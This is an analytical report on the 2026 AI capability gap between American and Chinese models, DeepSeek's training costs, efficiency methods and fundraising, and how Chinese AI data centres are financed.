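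Epoch AI's results support CAISI's placement of V4, giving it 149.2 points on Epoch's own index, close to GPT-5's 150.0. China's best model on that index was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4 and scored 151.0, between American models from October and November 2025. That puts China's best model five to six and a half months behind, although the margins of error for K2.6 and V4 overlap. CAISI's estimate of eight months is sound for V4 but probably a little high for China as a whole.

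### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and many observers took it as evidence that China had caught up. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the belief that Chinese models lagged by six to eight months. Moonshot published results on 35 tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). All three American models were less than two months old.

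Moonshot chose those tests, and 24 of the 35 involve images or agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). None covers hacking, biology or long documents, and few involve hard mathematics. scaling01 therefore compared K3 with earlier American models on two broader measures, looking in each case for the American models just below and just above it:

| Measure | Lag between neighbouring models | Lag between fitted trend lines |
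|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines its results into a weighted average from 0 to 100. It sets the weights by hand, and in July agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the total. Epoch AI's index estimates how hard each test is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones, so a high score on an easy test counts for less. scaling01 thinks Artificial Analysis's index measures everyday usefulness and Epoch's measures general capability. That seems fair, and it makes four to five months the better estimate of K3's overall lag.

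That estimate used a preliminary score of 155.5. Epoch AI later gave K3 a score of 157.3, which is still between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, so the estimated lag didn't change. But the margin of error for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so the American models closest to it could date from anywhere between late 2025 and April 2026.

K3 did less well at hacking. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it together soon after its release and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one exercise, a model has to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models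 finished it in six and seven.

The other exercise used 41 real faults in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is to make the target computer run code the attacker chooses, while the best American models achieved it in about 20 of the 41 cases. K3 still did better on both exercises than GLM-5.2, which a month earlier was the strongest open-weight model at hacking. These tests are preliminary and cover only one field, but they show how little one can learn about a particular capability from a general index.

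### Narrowing until summer, widening in autumn

Epoch AI's scores make it possible to follow the gap through the first half of 2026. Six Chinese models set a new national record between January and July. The lag in this table runs from the American record-holders just above and just below each of them, and the last column gives the distance to the best American model available on the day:

| Chinese model | Release | Score | Lag in months | Points behind |
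|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | 5.7–7.6 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March | 149.4 | 7.8–9.7 | 9.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.9 | 4.6–6.0 | 7.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 5.0–6.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | 5.2–6.0 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 | 5.2 |

The gap widened until the end of March, as OpenAI released two record-setting models in February and March. It then narrowed, and K3 accounted for most of the gain in points. Between January and July, the gap shrank by roughly one or two months, a small change given that each score is uncertain by about two points. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* drew the opposite conclusion from CAISI's evaluation in May. That reading was understandable for DeepSeek, but one model is weak evidence of China's overall direction.

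Other measures showed a faster catch-up. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 10% to 15% on average over the year to mid-2026, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap was about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, estimates the lag at two to three months. These percentages share some of the Arena figure's problems, and they also shrink automatically as both countries' models approach the top score on a test.

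The measured gap changed greatly within weeks, after Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October. The weight of tests with private questions or answers rose from 45% to 60%, and four complex agent tasks now make up 55% of the total. The best American model scored 58 on the new version and the best Chinese model scored 46. By 8 December these scores had risen to 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for MiniMax-M4, and no Chinese model was in the top ten, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

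The 12-point gap in October was about a fifth of the leader's score, while Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 3% earlier that month. No new model explains a jump of that size, so most of it must come from differences in what the tests measure. On one test that requires a model to carry out scientific research unaided, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open models scored less than 10%. Older tests with short questions could not have shown that difference.

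The January gap of 4 points, which Huxiu contrasts with the 18 points in December, comes from an older version of the index, so the two figures aren't comparable. The rise from 12 to 18 points is better evidence because both figures come from version 5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models in November. Z.ai and MiniMax followed with their own in early December, but MiniMax-M4 only matched Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Over the whole period, China's best score rose by one point and the best American score by seven.

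Six weeks is a short period, and all three leading American companies happened to release models during it. A strong Chinese release could reverse part of the change, as K3 did in July. But other recent estimates also point to a longer lag. Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months at the end of November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap between released models most likely narrowed in the spring and summer of 2026 and has widened since October. It is probably now closer to the seven-month average of earlier years than to Zhang's estimate of two or three months.

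### Models that American companies hold back

All these comparisons depend on which models the public can use, or at least which ones outsiders can test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how much that can matter. Anthropic's staff had it from 24 February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until 7 April and then gave it only to selected organisations. Using a score from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, scaling01 estimates that the model would score 161 on Epoch AI's version, with a range of 158 to 166.

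Counting Mythos Preview barely affects K3's lag. K3 scores 157.3, and the first released American model to exceed that was GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March. If Mythos Preview counts from the day Anthropic's staff received it, the American frontier passed K3's level nine days earlier. A capability lag measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, so the leader's progress beyond that level doesn't change it.

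The effect is much larger for projections. From the trend up to July, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone suggested late December 2026, just under nine months after the announcement. Measuring from the date Anthropic's staff first had the model adds six weeks. These projections extrapolate from a few data points, and the Mythos Preview score they use is itself an estimate. But even the shortest projected lag is well above K3's lag of four to five months.

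A forum post from the spring, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, gives a similar contrast for Kimi K2.6. Artificial Analysis scored K2.6 slightly above Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out about two and a half months earlier. The post estimates a true gap of about six months after accounting for Anthropic's internal use of Mythos since February. It assumes that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. If Chinese companies hold models back longer, the estimate is too high.

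Delayed American releases can also distort the trend, because Chinese models seem to catch up during the delay and then suddenly fall behind. In July scaling01 suspected that K3 looked so strong partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models, and presumed that GPT-6 had already finished training. Some of the widening in autumn may therefore be a lead that already existed in the summer but that outsiders could not yet measure.

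## DeepSeek, from self-funding to outside investors

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that took no outside money until 2026, is the example people cite most often against the power of capital. In January 2025 it released a model about as good as OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, and it said the main training run behind that model cost under $6 million. By November 2026 DeepSeek had raised about $23 billion and was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai.

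### Three years without investors

Liang Wenfeng made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades on the predictions of computer models. The fund needed AI chips for its own work, and by 2021 it had put about 1 billion yuan (roughly $155 million) into a cluster of some 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The United States restricted sales of such chips to China the following year. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's chips and money.

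DeepSeek therefore started with a good deal of capital but no outside investors. In July 2024 Liang told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that the company's problem was the American embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Since he answered to no outside shareholders, he could put off earning revenue and give the models away.

DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, on 26 December 2024. In the company's own tests, it roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed on 20 January 2025. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

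A week later, on 27 January, investors took fright and Nvidia's market value fell by $589 billion, according to Beliūnas (2026) in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 an "AI Sputnik moment", according to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, an article from the Chinese news service Yicai. Investors worried that AI companies would need far fewer chips if $6 million could pay for a frontier model. But a developer that learns to train more cheaply can also spend the savings on a bigger model or on serving more users. Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer. The $6 million also covered much less than many investors assumed.

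### What the $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the number by multiplying the hours that chips spent on the final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
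| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pretraining took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. According to the technical report, the published figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes salaries, data and the price of the chips, which DeepSeek bought rather than rented. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure, although DeepSeek could reuse them for other models.

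DeepSeek trained R1 from V3 at little extra cost. The version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 gives 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Most of that went to R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The V3 and R1 runs together cost about $5.9 million, though some headlines presented $294,000 as the cost of R1.

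Estimates of the full cost vary because they measure different things. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final training runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of research compute. If the same range applied to DeepSeek, V3's $5.6 million final run implies research compute worth roughly $25 million to $58 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis instead counted all the chips DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use. In January 2025 it estimated that they had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. It relied on industry contacts rather than financial accounts, and its count included chips weaker than the H100.

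Leaked figures show that DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan and a net loss of 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, according to press reports cited in 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026), an article from Tencent's news service. These figures imply costs of about 1.19 billion yuan ($176 million), more than thirty times the published cost of V3, at a company with about 300 employees. The total includes the cost of serving customers, but it would normally include only part of what the company paid for new chips, since accountants spread that cost over several years.

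V3's final training run was still cheap compared with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024. Llama's final run took 30.8 million hours on H100 chips, eleven times as many hours as V3's, and V3 scored higher on most tests.

It is unclear how unusual V3's low training cost was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 was at best in line with the industry's trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, and that V3's quality corresponded to about half the compute of the leading American models. It would then be normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as an American model from the previous year. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, and Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions. He runs a competitor and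 was arguing for export controls, and the fourfold rate is his own estimate. Still, his comparison is fairer than comparing the cost of a final training run in China with an entire budget in America.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving came from mixture-of-experts layers. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every parameter to process each token. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 small networks, called experts, and one more that is always active. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

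A standard approximation shows what this saves. With N for the number of parameters active per token and D for the number of tokens in the training text, training takes about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

floating-point operations. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model with all 671 billion parameters active would have needed 18 times as much. It would probably also have been a better model, so the true gain in efficiency is smaller than 18.

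The method still requires the chips to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, and its router can overload a few experts while the others sit idle. To balance the load, DeepSeek adjusted the router's scores during training, lowering them slightly for busy experts and raising them slightly for idle ones.

Another method compresses the memory that a model needs while it writes. To produce the next token, a model uses information from all the earlier ones, and it stores a set of numbers for each to avoid recalculating them. V3 has 128 attention heads, the parts that retrieve this information. In the usual design, every head stores two lists of 128 numbers per token in each layer, which makes 32,768. V3 compresses these into 512 shared numbers, which it expands when needed, and stores another 64 for the token's position. The total is 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer than in the usual design.

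At two bytes per number, V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token across its 61 layers. Llama 3.1 405B, which reduces memory use by a different method, needs 516 kilobytes. For a document of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs 7 gigabytes and Llama needs 52. Each chip can therefore serve more users at once, which is one reason DeepSeek can charge low prices.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take up half the memory and can be processed up to twice as fast, but rounding errors build up, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. To make up for the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek arranged the work so that chips could exchange data while they calculated.

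Rivals could copy nearly all of this, because DeepSeek published the methods along with the models. Google researchers had already described one of them, mixture-of-experts layers for language models, in 2017. Meta switched to such layers for Llama 4 in April 2025, and Moonshot based Kimi K2 on V3's design, including its compressed attention memory. These methods also make a richer company's compute more productive, so they don't narrow its lead. American companies gain less from the trick for slow connections, but only because their chips have faster ones.

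Having fewer resources may still have helped DeepSeek in another way. In a leaked talk to investors in May 2026, Liang argued that American companies take cost control less seriously because they don't have to, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. His claim seems plausible for 2024. If so, a company with few chips has an advantage in finding savings, but not in preventing competitors from adopting them.

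### Two funding rounds in 2026

DeepSeek's independence became harder to sustain as rivals raised money and listed their shares. Its employees held share options, but no outside investor had ever valued the company, so nobody knew what the options were worth. Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent each hired away a core contributor to DeepSeek's models, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). Rising computing costs led Liang to reconsider his resistance to outside capital, according to Li's *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (2026).

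Both of the resulting rounds have closed:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| From Liang himself | about 20 billion yuan | none recorded |
| From Tencent | about 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From the battery maker CATL and its affiliates | about 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |
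| Completion | by June 2026 | registered on 17 November 2026 |

DeepSeek's founder, Liang, supplied about 39% of the money in its first outside funding round. Outsiders put in about 31 billion yuan ($4.6 billion). KPMG's figure of $7.4 billion in venture capital therefore includes Liang's contribution. All the recorded money in the second round came from outsiders.

Early reports disagreed about the size of the second round. In early October, Peng (2026) reported at least $12 billion in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, while other outlets already expected up to $15 billion. The target had risen from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). Citing The Information, 杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* that DeepSeek enlarged the round because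 the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising and it wanted a reserve in case an AI bubble burst.

DeepSeek had not published the terms of its fundraising when Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) described the company's registration records. Those records list 31 new investors in a partnership that now owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). If those investors paid 105.5 billion yuan for that stake, the whole company is worth about 611 billion yuan, close to the 615.5 billion valuation reported in the press.

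The investors got no say in how Liang runs the company. In both rounds they invested through partnerships that hold DeepSeek's shares, and they received no votes. The one exception in the first round was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which paid about 980 million yuan for a direct stake. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that some investors in the second round asked for better terms and learned that there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek gave them little information about itself and turned some would-be investors away. It could almost certainly have raised money earlier, so its years without investors reflect Liang's preference more than any shortage of willing investors in China.

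The Shanghai listing is still a plan. In September, the investment bank CITIC Securities was examining DeepSeek's books but had not signed the formal agreement that precedes a listing, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026). By late October, DeepSeek was speeding up its preparations and might list early in 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

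### The leaked investor talk

In July 2026, a transcript of a nearly four-hour meeting that Liang had held with investors two months earlier began to circulate on Chinese social media. Feng (2026) reports that DeepSeek did not confirm its authenticity. Huxiu, which published a version dated 20 May, warned that speech-recognition software had produced the text, an AI system had tidied it up, and names and numbers might be wrong. Bloomberg reported in July that Liang had paused the second round partly out of frustration at online accounts of his remarks to investors. This is some evidence that the transcript is real, but its figures may still be wrong.

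According to the transcript, Liang blamed China's lag on a shortage of compute. He said that Chinese and American researchers were about equally able, but that those with fewer chips could run fewer experiments and so learned less. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 more than a year earlier. SemiAnalysis may have counted High-Flyer's chips and weaker chips that Liang left out, or its estimate may have been too high. Liang also had reasons to give a low number, since he was asking for money and US officials were watching where restricted chips went.

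Zhang writes that DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power, and hoped to cut the lag to between three and six months. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives a lag of six to 18 months for Chinese AI as a whole. CAISI's tests put DeepSeek's V4 eight months behind, which is within Li's range but below Zhang's. Liang may have been allowing for American companies' unreleased models, or emphasising a gap he wanted investors to help him close.

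Liang's most quoted remark was "We simply can't afford to train the largest models", as worded in *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). He believed that the largest American models had about 800 billion active parameters, while the best Chinese ones had tens of billions. American companies don't publish this number, so outsiders can't check it. He added that DeepSeek could not train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

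His remark makes little sense if it refers only to the final run on rented chips, because the first round's $7.4 billion would cover that run. Going from V3's 37 billion active parameters to 800 billion multiplies the compute by 21.6 if the training text stays the same. At the $2 per chip-hour used in V3's published figures, pretraining would then cost about $115 million. If the text grew by the same factor, to an implausible 320 trillion tokens, the cost would be about $2.5 billion.

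It makes more sense for a whole research programme. If the final run is a tenth of research compute, as it was at OpenAI, research compute for the larger version would cost $25 billion. Time is also a limit. On 20,000 chips, the smaller run would take four months and the larger one seven years, with no chips left for experiments or customers. DeepSeek was therefore limited by how much compute it could get within a year or so, which depended on both money and access to chips.

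Liang was less consistent about data. He said in one answer that DeepSeek could not afford as much high-quality data labelling as American companies, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. In a later answer he said that money had little to do with the problem, because DeepSeek already had enough to expand labelling as fast as possible. Both answers could be true at different times, since money can only do so much to help a company that started late catch up. But the transcript only weakly supports any claim that a shortage of money alone explains DeepSeek's lag.

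He also told the investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". Within weeks a state fund had bought a small stake, and state investors supplied about 28 billion yuan of the second round. The remark was accurate in a narrow sense, because the state money bought shares and was not given as grants.

DeepSeek probably did not need the second round to stay in business. According to Huxiu's summary of the talk, Liang expected annual recurring revenue of $1 billion to cover all costs, including research. In September he reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had reached that level and that higher prices had not driven customers away. The revenue reported for January to July equals an annual rate of only about $120 million, so the claim can be true only if sales rose very steeply in the summer. If it is true, the $15.8 billion was meant to fund growth, above all in compute.

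### What the case shows about capital

DeepSeek had raised no venture funding as of January 2025, so V3 and R1 are good evidence that outside investment poorly predicts what a single company can do. The models are weaker evidence that capital is unimportant, because Liang had paid for a large stock of chips before he founded the company. DeepSeek also had OpenAI's o1 to follow, and catching up takes less compute than being first.

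Liang's decision to accept outside investors suggests that capital matters. In 2024 he said that only chips were scarce, but two years later he gave up part of the company to pay for more of them and to keep his staff. Founders raise money for other reasons too, and high valuations made 2026 a good year to do it. But Liang had refused investors for three years when he could have had them on easy terms, so his decision is stronger evidence than most founders' fundraising.

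DeepSeek has not yet released a model that shows the effect of the new funding. V4 came out in April 2026, before either round closed, and the money from the second round arrived only in the autumn. If a lack of capital held DeepSeek back, its lag should shrink during 2027. If a lack of chips did, much of the money will go toward higher prices for the same number of chips, as the rising prices behind the larger second round already suggest.

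## Who pays for China's data centres

DeepSeek's $15.8 billion second funding round equals about a ninth of what Chinese companies plan to spend on AI data centres and chips in 2026. *Examining China's AI Financing* (Tian and Wright, 2026), by Rhodium Group, an American research firm that follows China's economy, gives the fullest account of who pays for the rest. The 6-to-1 ratio between American and Chinese data-centre spending also comes from the report's figures.

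### The 932-billion-yuan forecast

Rhodium surveyed 13 companies of four kinds:

| Group | Companies |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu |
| Huawei and the telecom companies | Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom |
| Model developers | Z.ai, MiniMax |
| Independent data-centre operators | GDS, VNET, RangeIDC, Aofei |

Rhodium Group uses companies' spending plans to forecast Chinese AI capex of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026. That is a rise of 103%, which implies about 459 billion yuan in 2025. Rhodium estimates American data-centre investment at around $800 billion in 2026, or 5.8 times as much. It expects Chinese capex of "over 1.2 trillion yuan" in 2027, but its growth rate of 39% and dollar figure of $193 billion both imply about 1.3 trillion.

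The forecast evidently covers more than the 13 companies, because Rhodium names ByteDance, which is not in the sample, as the largest contributor to this year's increase. ByteDance is unlisted and publishes little about its finances, so the largest part of the increase is the hardest to check. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had capex of 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. At that pace they would account for a little under half of the forecast, leaving most of the rest to ByteDance, Huawei and the three state-owned telecom companies. The independent operators are small. According to The Bamboo Works (2026), VNET plans to spend 10 to 12 billion yuan this year, about 1% of the total.

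Forecasts of this spending have changed quickly. In November 2025 Goldman Sachs expected leading Chinese companies to spend more than $70 billion in 2026 and American ones about $490 billion, according to Semafor's *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China’s AI capabilities* (2025). Rhodium's figures ten months later were twice as high for China and 63% higher for the United States, although the two forecasts may not count the same companies.

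BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, cites an earlier Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025. That estimate probably used a narrower count for China, because ten times 459 billion yuan is more than $600 billion, well above what Goldman expected American companies to spend even in 2026. The two estimates therefore do not show that the ratio fell from ten to six in a year.

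The two countries are much closer when measured by electrical capacity. The United States had 52 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025 and China had 28, according to International Energy Agency figures in Caixin Global (2026). The agency expects the United States to have 100 gigawatts and China 67 by 2030, which would narrow the ratio from 1.9 to 1.5 but widen the absolute gap. Land and construction are cheaper in China, so the same amount of money builds more there. But the capacity figures include data centres that do no AI work, and a gigawatt of older chips does less computing than a gigawatt of new ones.

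### Loans in China, bonds in America

In 2026 hyperscalers' profits no longer comfortably covered their data centres in either country:

| | Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow, all of 2025 | 170 billion yuan | $191 billion |
| Free cash flow, first half of 2026 | −16 billion yuan | $14 billion |

Rhodium Group compares a full year with a half-year, which exaggerates the fall. Half of the 2025 figures would be 85 billion yuan for the Chinese companies and about $96 billion for the American ones. On that basis, the American companies' free cash flow fell by about 85%, and the Chinese companies' disappeared.

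The negative Chinese figure also depends on when Tencent paid its bills. In the second quarter Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related payments in advance, nearly as much as its capex of 59 billion. Without those payments the three companies would have had free cash flow of about 35 billion yuan, still less than half the 2025 average.

The cloud companies' profits are under pressure in China. In 2025, 57% of their revenue depended on Chinese consumers, through online shopping, entertainment and advertising, according to Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账* (2026), a detailed account of the Rhodium study. Operating profit at Alibaba's shopping business fell by 44% in its latest financial year, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan.

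American hyperscalers have made up the difference by borrowing. In the first half of 2026, the five companies took on $163 billion more debt than they repaid, mostly in long-term bonds, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. They also borrow in ways that don't appear as debt in their accounts. In a common arrangement described by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a separate company builds the data centre with money from private lenders, and the hyperscaler owns a minority stake and signs a long lease. The company set up to build Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, for example, raised $27 billion in loans and $3 billion in equity, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. Caixin Global cites an estimate from the credit-rating agency Moody's that six large American providers have about $1.2 trillion of leases, including some that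 haven't started.

Chinese companies fund AI from operating cash flow, share sales and bank loans, and hardly use bonds. Credit is cheap for the big ones. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, while the five American companies paid an average of about 4.4% on long-term bonds. Tencent and Baidu could borrow at about 2.6% by issuing yuan bonds. According to Huxiu, Rhodium's explanation for why companies still use bank loans is that banks ask for less disclosure than bond investors and like data centres as collateral. ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China in September 2026.

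### What the models earn

Revenue from AI models covers little of this spending in either country. Rhodium's estimates of annual recurring revenue appear in Huxiu and China Money Network, with the ratio of some companies' valuations to that revenue:

| Company | Annual recurring revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 21 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34 |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | |
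| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 46 |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | 50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 163 |

All Chinese models together earn about $10.7 billion a year, a tenth of the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that this revenue covers less than 8% of China's AI capex in 2026. The equivalent US figure is only 13%, excluding Google's models. By this measure, the American boom is only somewhat better supported than the Chinese one.

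Both percentages understate the revenue from AI. Data centres also serve customers who run their own software, and some companies earn money from AI without selling it. Tencent's advertising revenue, which does not count as model revenue, rose by 22% in the second quarter to 43.6 billion yuan, and the company credited AI with much of the increase.

Low prices explain more of the revenue gap than low usage. Chinese users and companies processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. Most leading Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50 for a standard task, compared with $2 to $4 for the best Claude models, according to Artificial Analysis estimates cited by Huxiu. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 200 million daily users but brings in less than a million yuan a day.

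Growth has not yet made Chinese developers more profitable. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, fell from 41% to 26% at Z.ai and from 25% to 18% at MiniMax. Anthropic's is around 65%, and OpenAI's was reportedly 39% in the first quarter. American developers' revenue is vulnerable because it depends on few customers. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from two programming tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, whose owners could switch to a cheaper model.

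### Why Chinese venture capital is scarce

Independent developers need money from shareholders because they can't borrow as hyperscalers do. Most of their value lies in their researchers, whom a bank can't take as collateral. State-owned banks have begun to offer "token loans", based on how much computing a company uses, but these are typically for several million yuan, according to Caixin Global (2026). Even DeepSeek's cheap final training run for V3 cost about 37 million yuan at rental prices for the chips.

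Venture capital funds raise money from investors, put it into start-ups, and pay it back when a start-up lists its shares or finds a buyer. Investors can then put that money into the next fund. In China this cycle slowed for several years. Yap describes a three-year fundraising drought from which early-stage investors are only now recovering. Newly registered venture funds held 154 billion yuan ($22.8 billion) in the first five months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

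Before 2018, foreign firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs played a major role in financing Chinese technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from buying into private Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and has required them to report investments in developers of systems above 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, falls between the two limits. The rule exempted shares traded on a stock exchange, which gave developers another reason to list.

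Beijing restricts foreign money too. DeepSeek's first funding round was closed to foreign investors, according to a Caixin cover story republished by Global Neighbours. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would review Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and the two companies have since separated. Such reviews make investors less likely to exit through a sale to a foreign buyer. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) finds that company sales and listings are recovering but remain selective and mostly domestic.

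The state has replaced some of this money, but little state money has gone to model developers, which rely mainly on private investors. According to Huxiu, government guidance funds and other state investment companies have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, and banks, most of them state-owned, have supplied another 14%. Chips are an industrial policy priority, and a chip factory is an asset that officials can inspect and banks can lend against.

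State investors are also cautious about young companies. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High the Lead Investor is Far Away* (2024) argues that decades of bad investments have left Chinese financial institutions with losses they would rather postpone, so they back large, established firms. State investors put large sums into DeepSeek, for example, only after it had become one of China's best-known companies.

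China's big technology companies fill part of the gap. Tencent has invested in all five of the leading start-ups (DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun) and Alibaba in three, according to WireScreen (2026). Both companies also build competing models. Their support may shrink now that they have little free cash.

The shortage eased abruptly in 2026, at least for the best-known developers. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, counting private rounds and share sales. DeepSeek's second round had not yet closed by then.

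### Listings in Hong Kong and New York

Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax the next day. MiniMax's shares more than doubled on their first day, but the sums raised were modest by American standards. Six Chinese AI and chip companies, including these two, listed in Hong Kong that month and raised $3.6 billion in total, according to The Wire China (2026).

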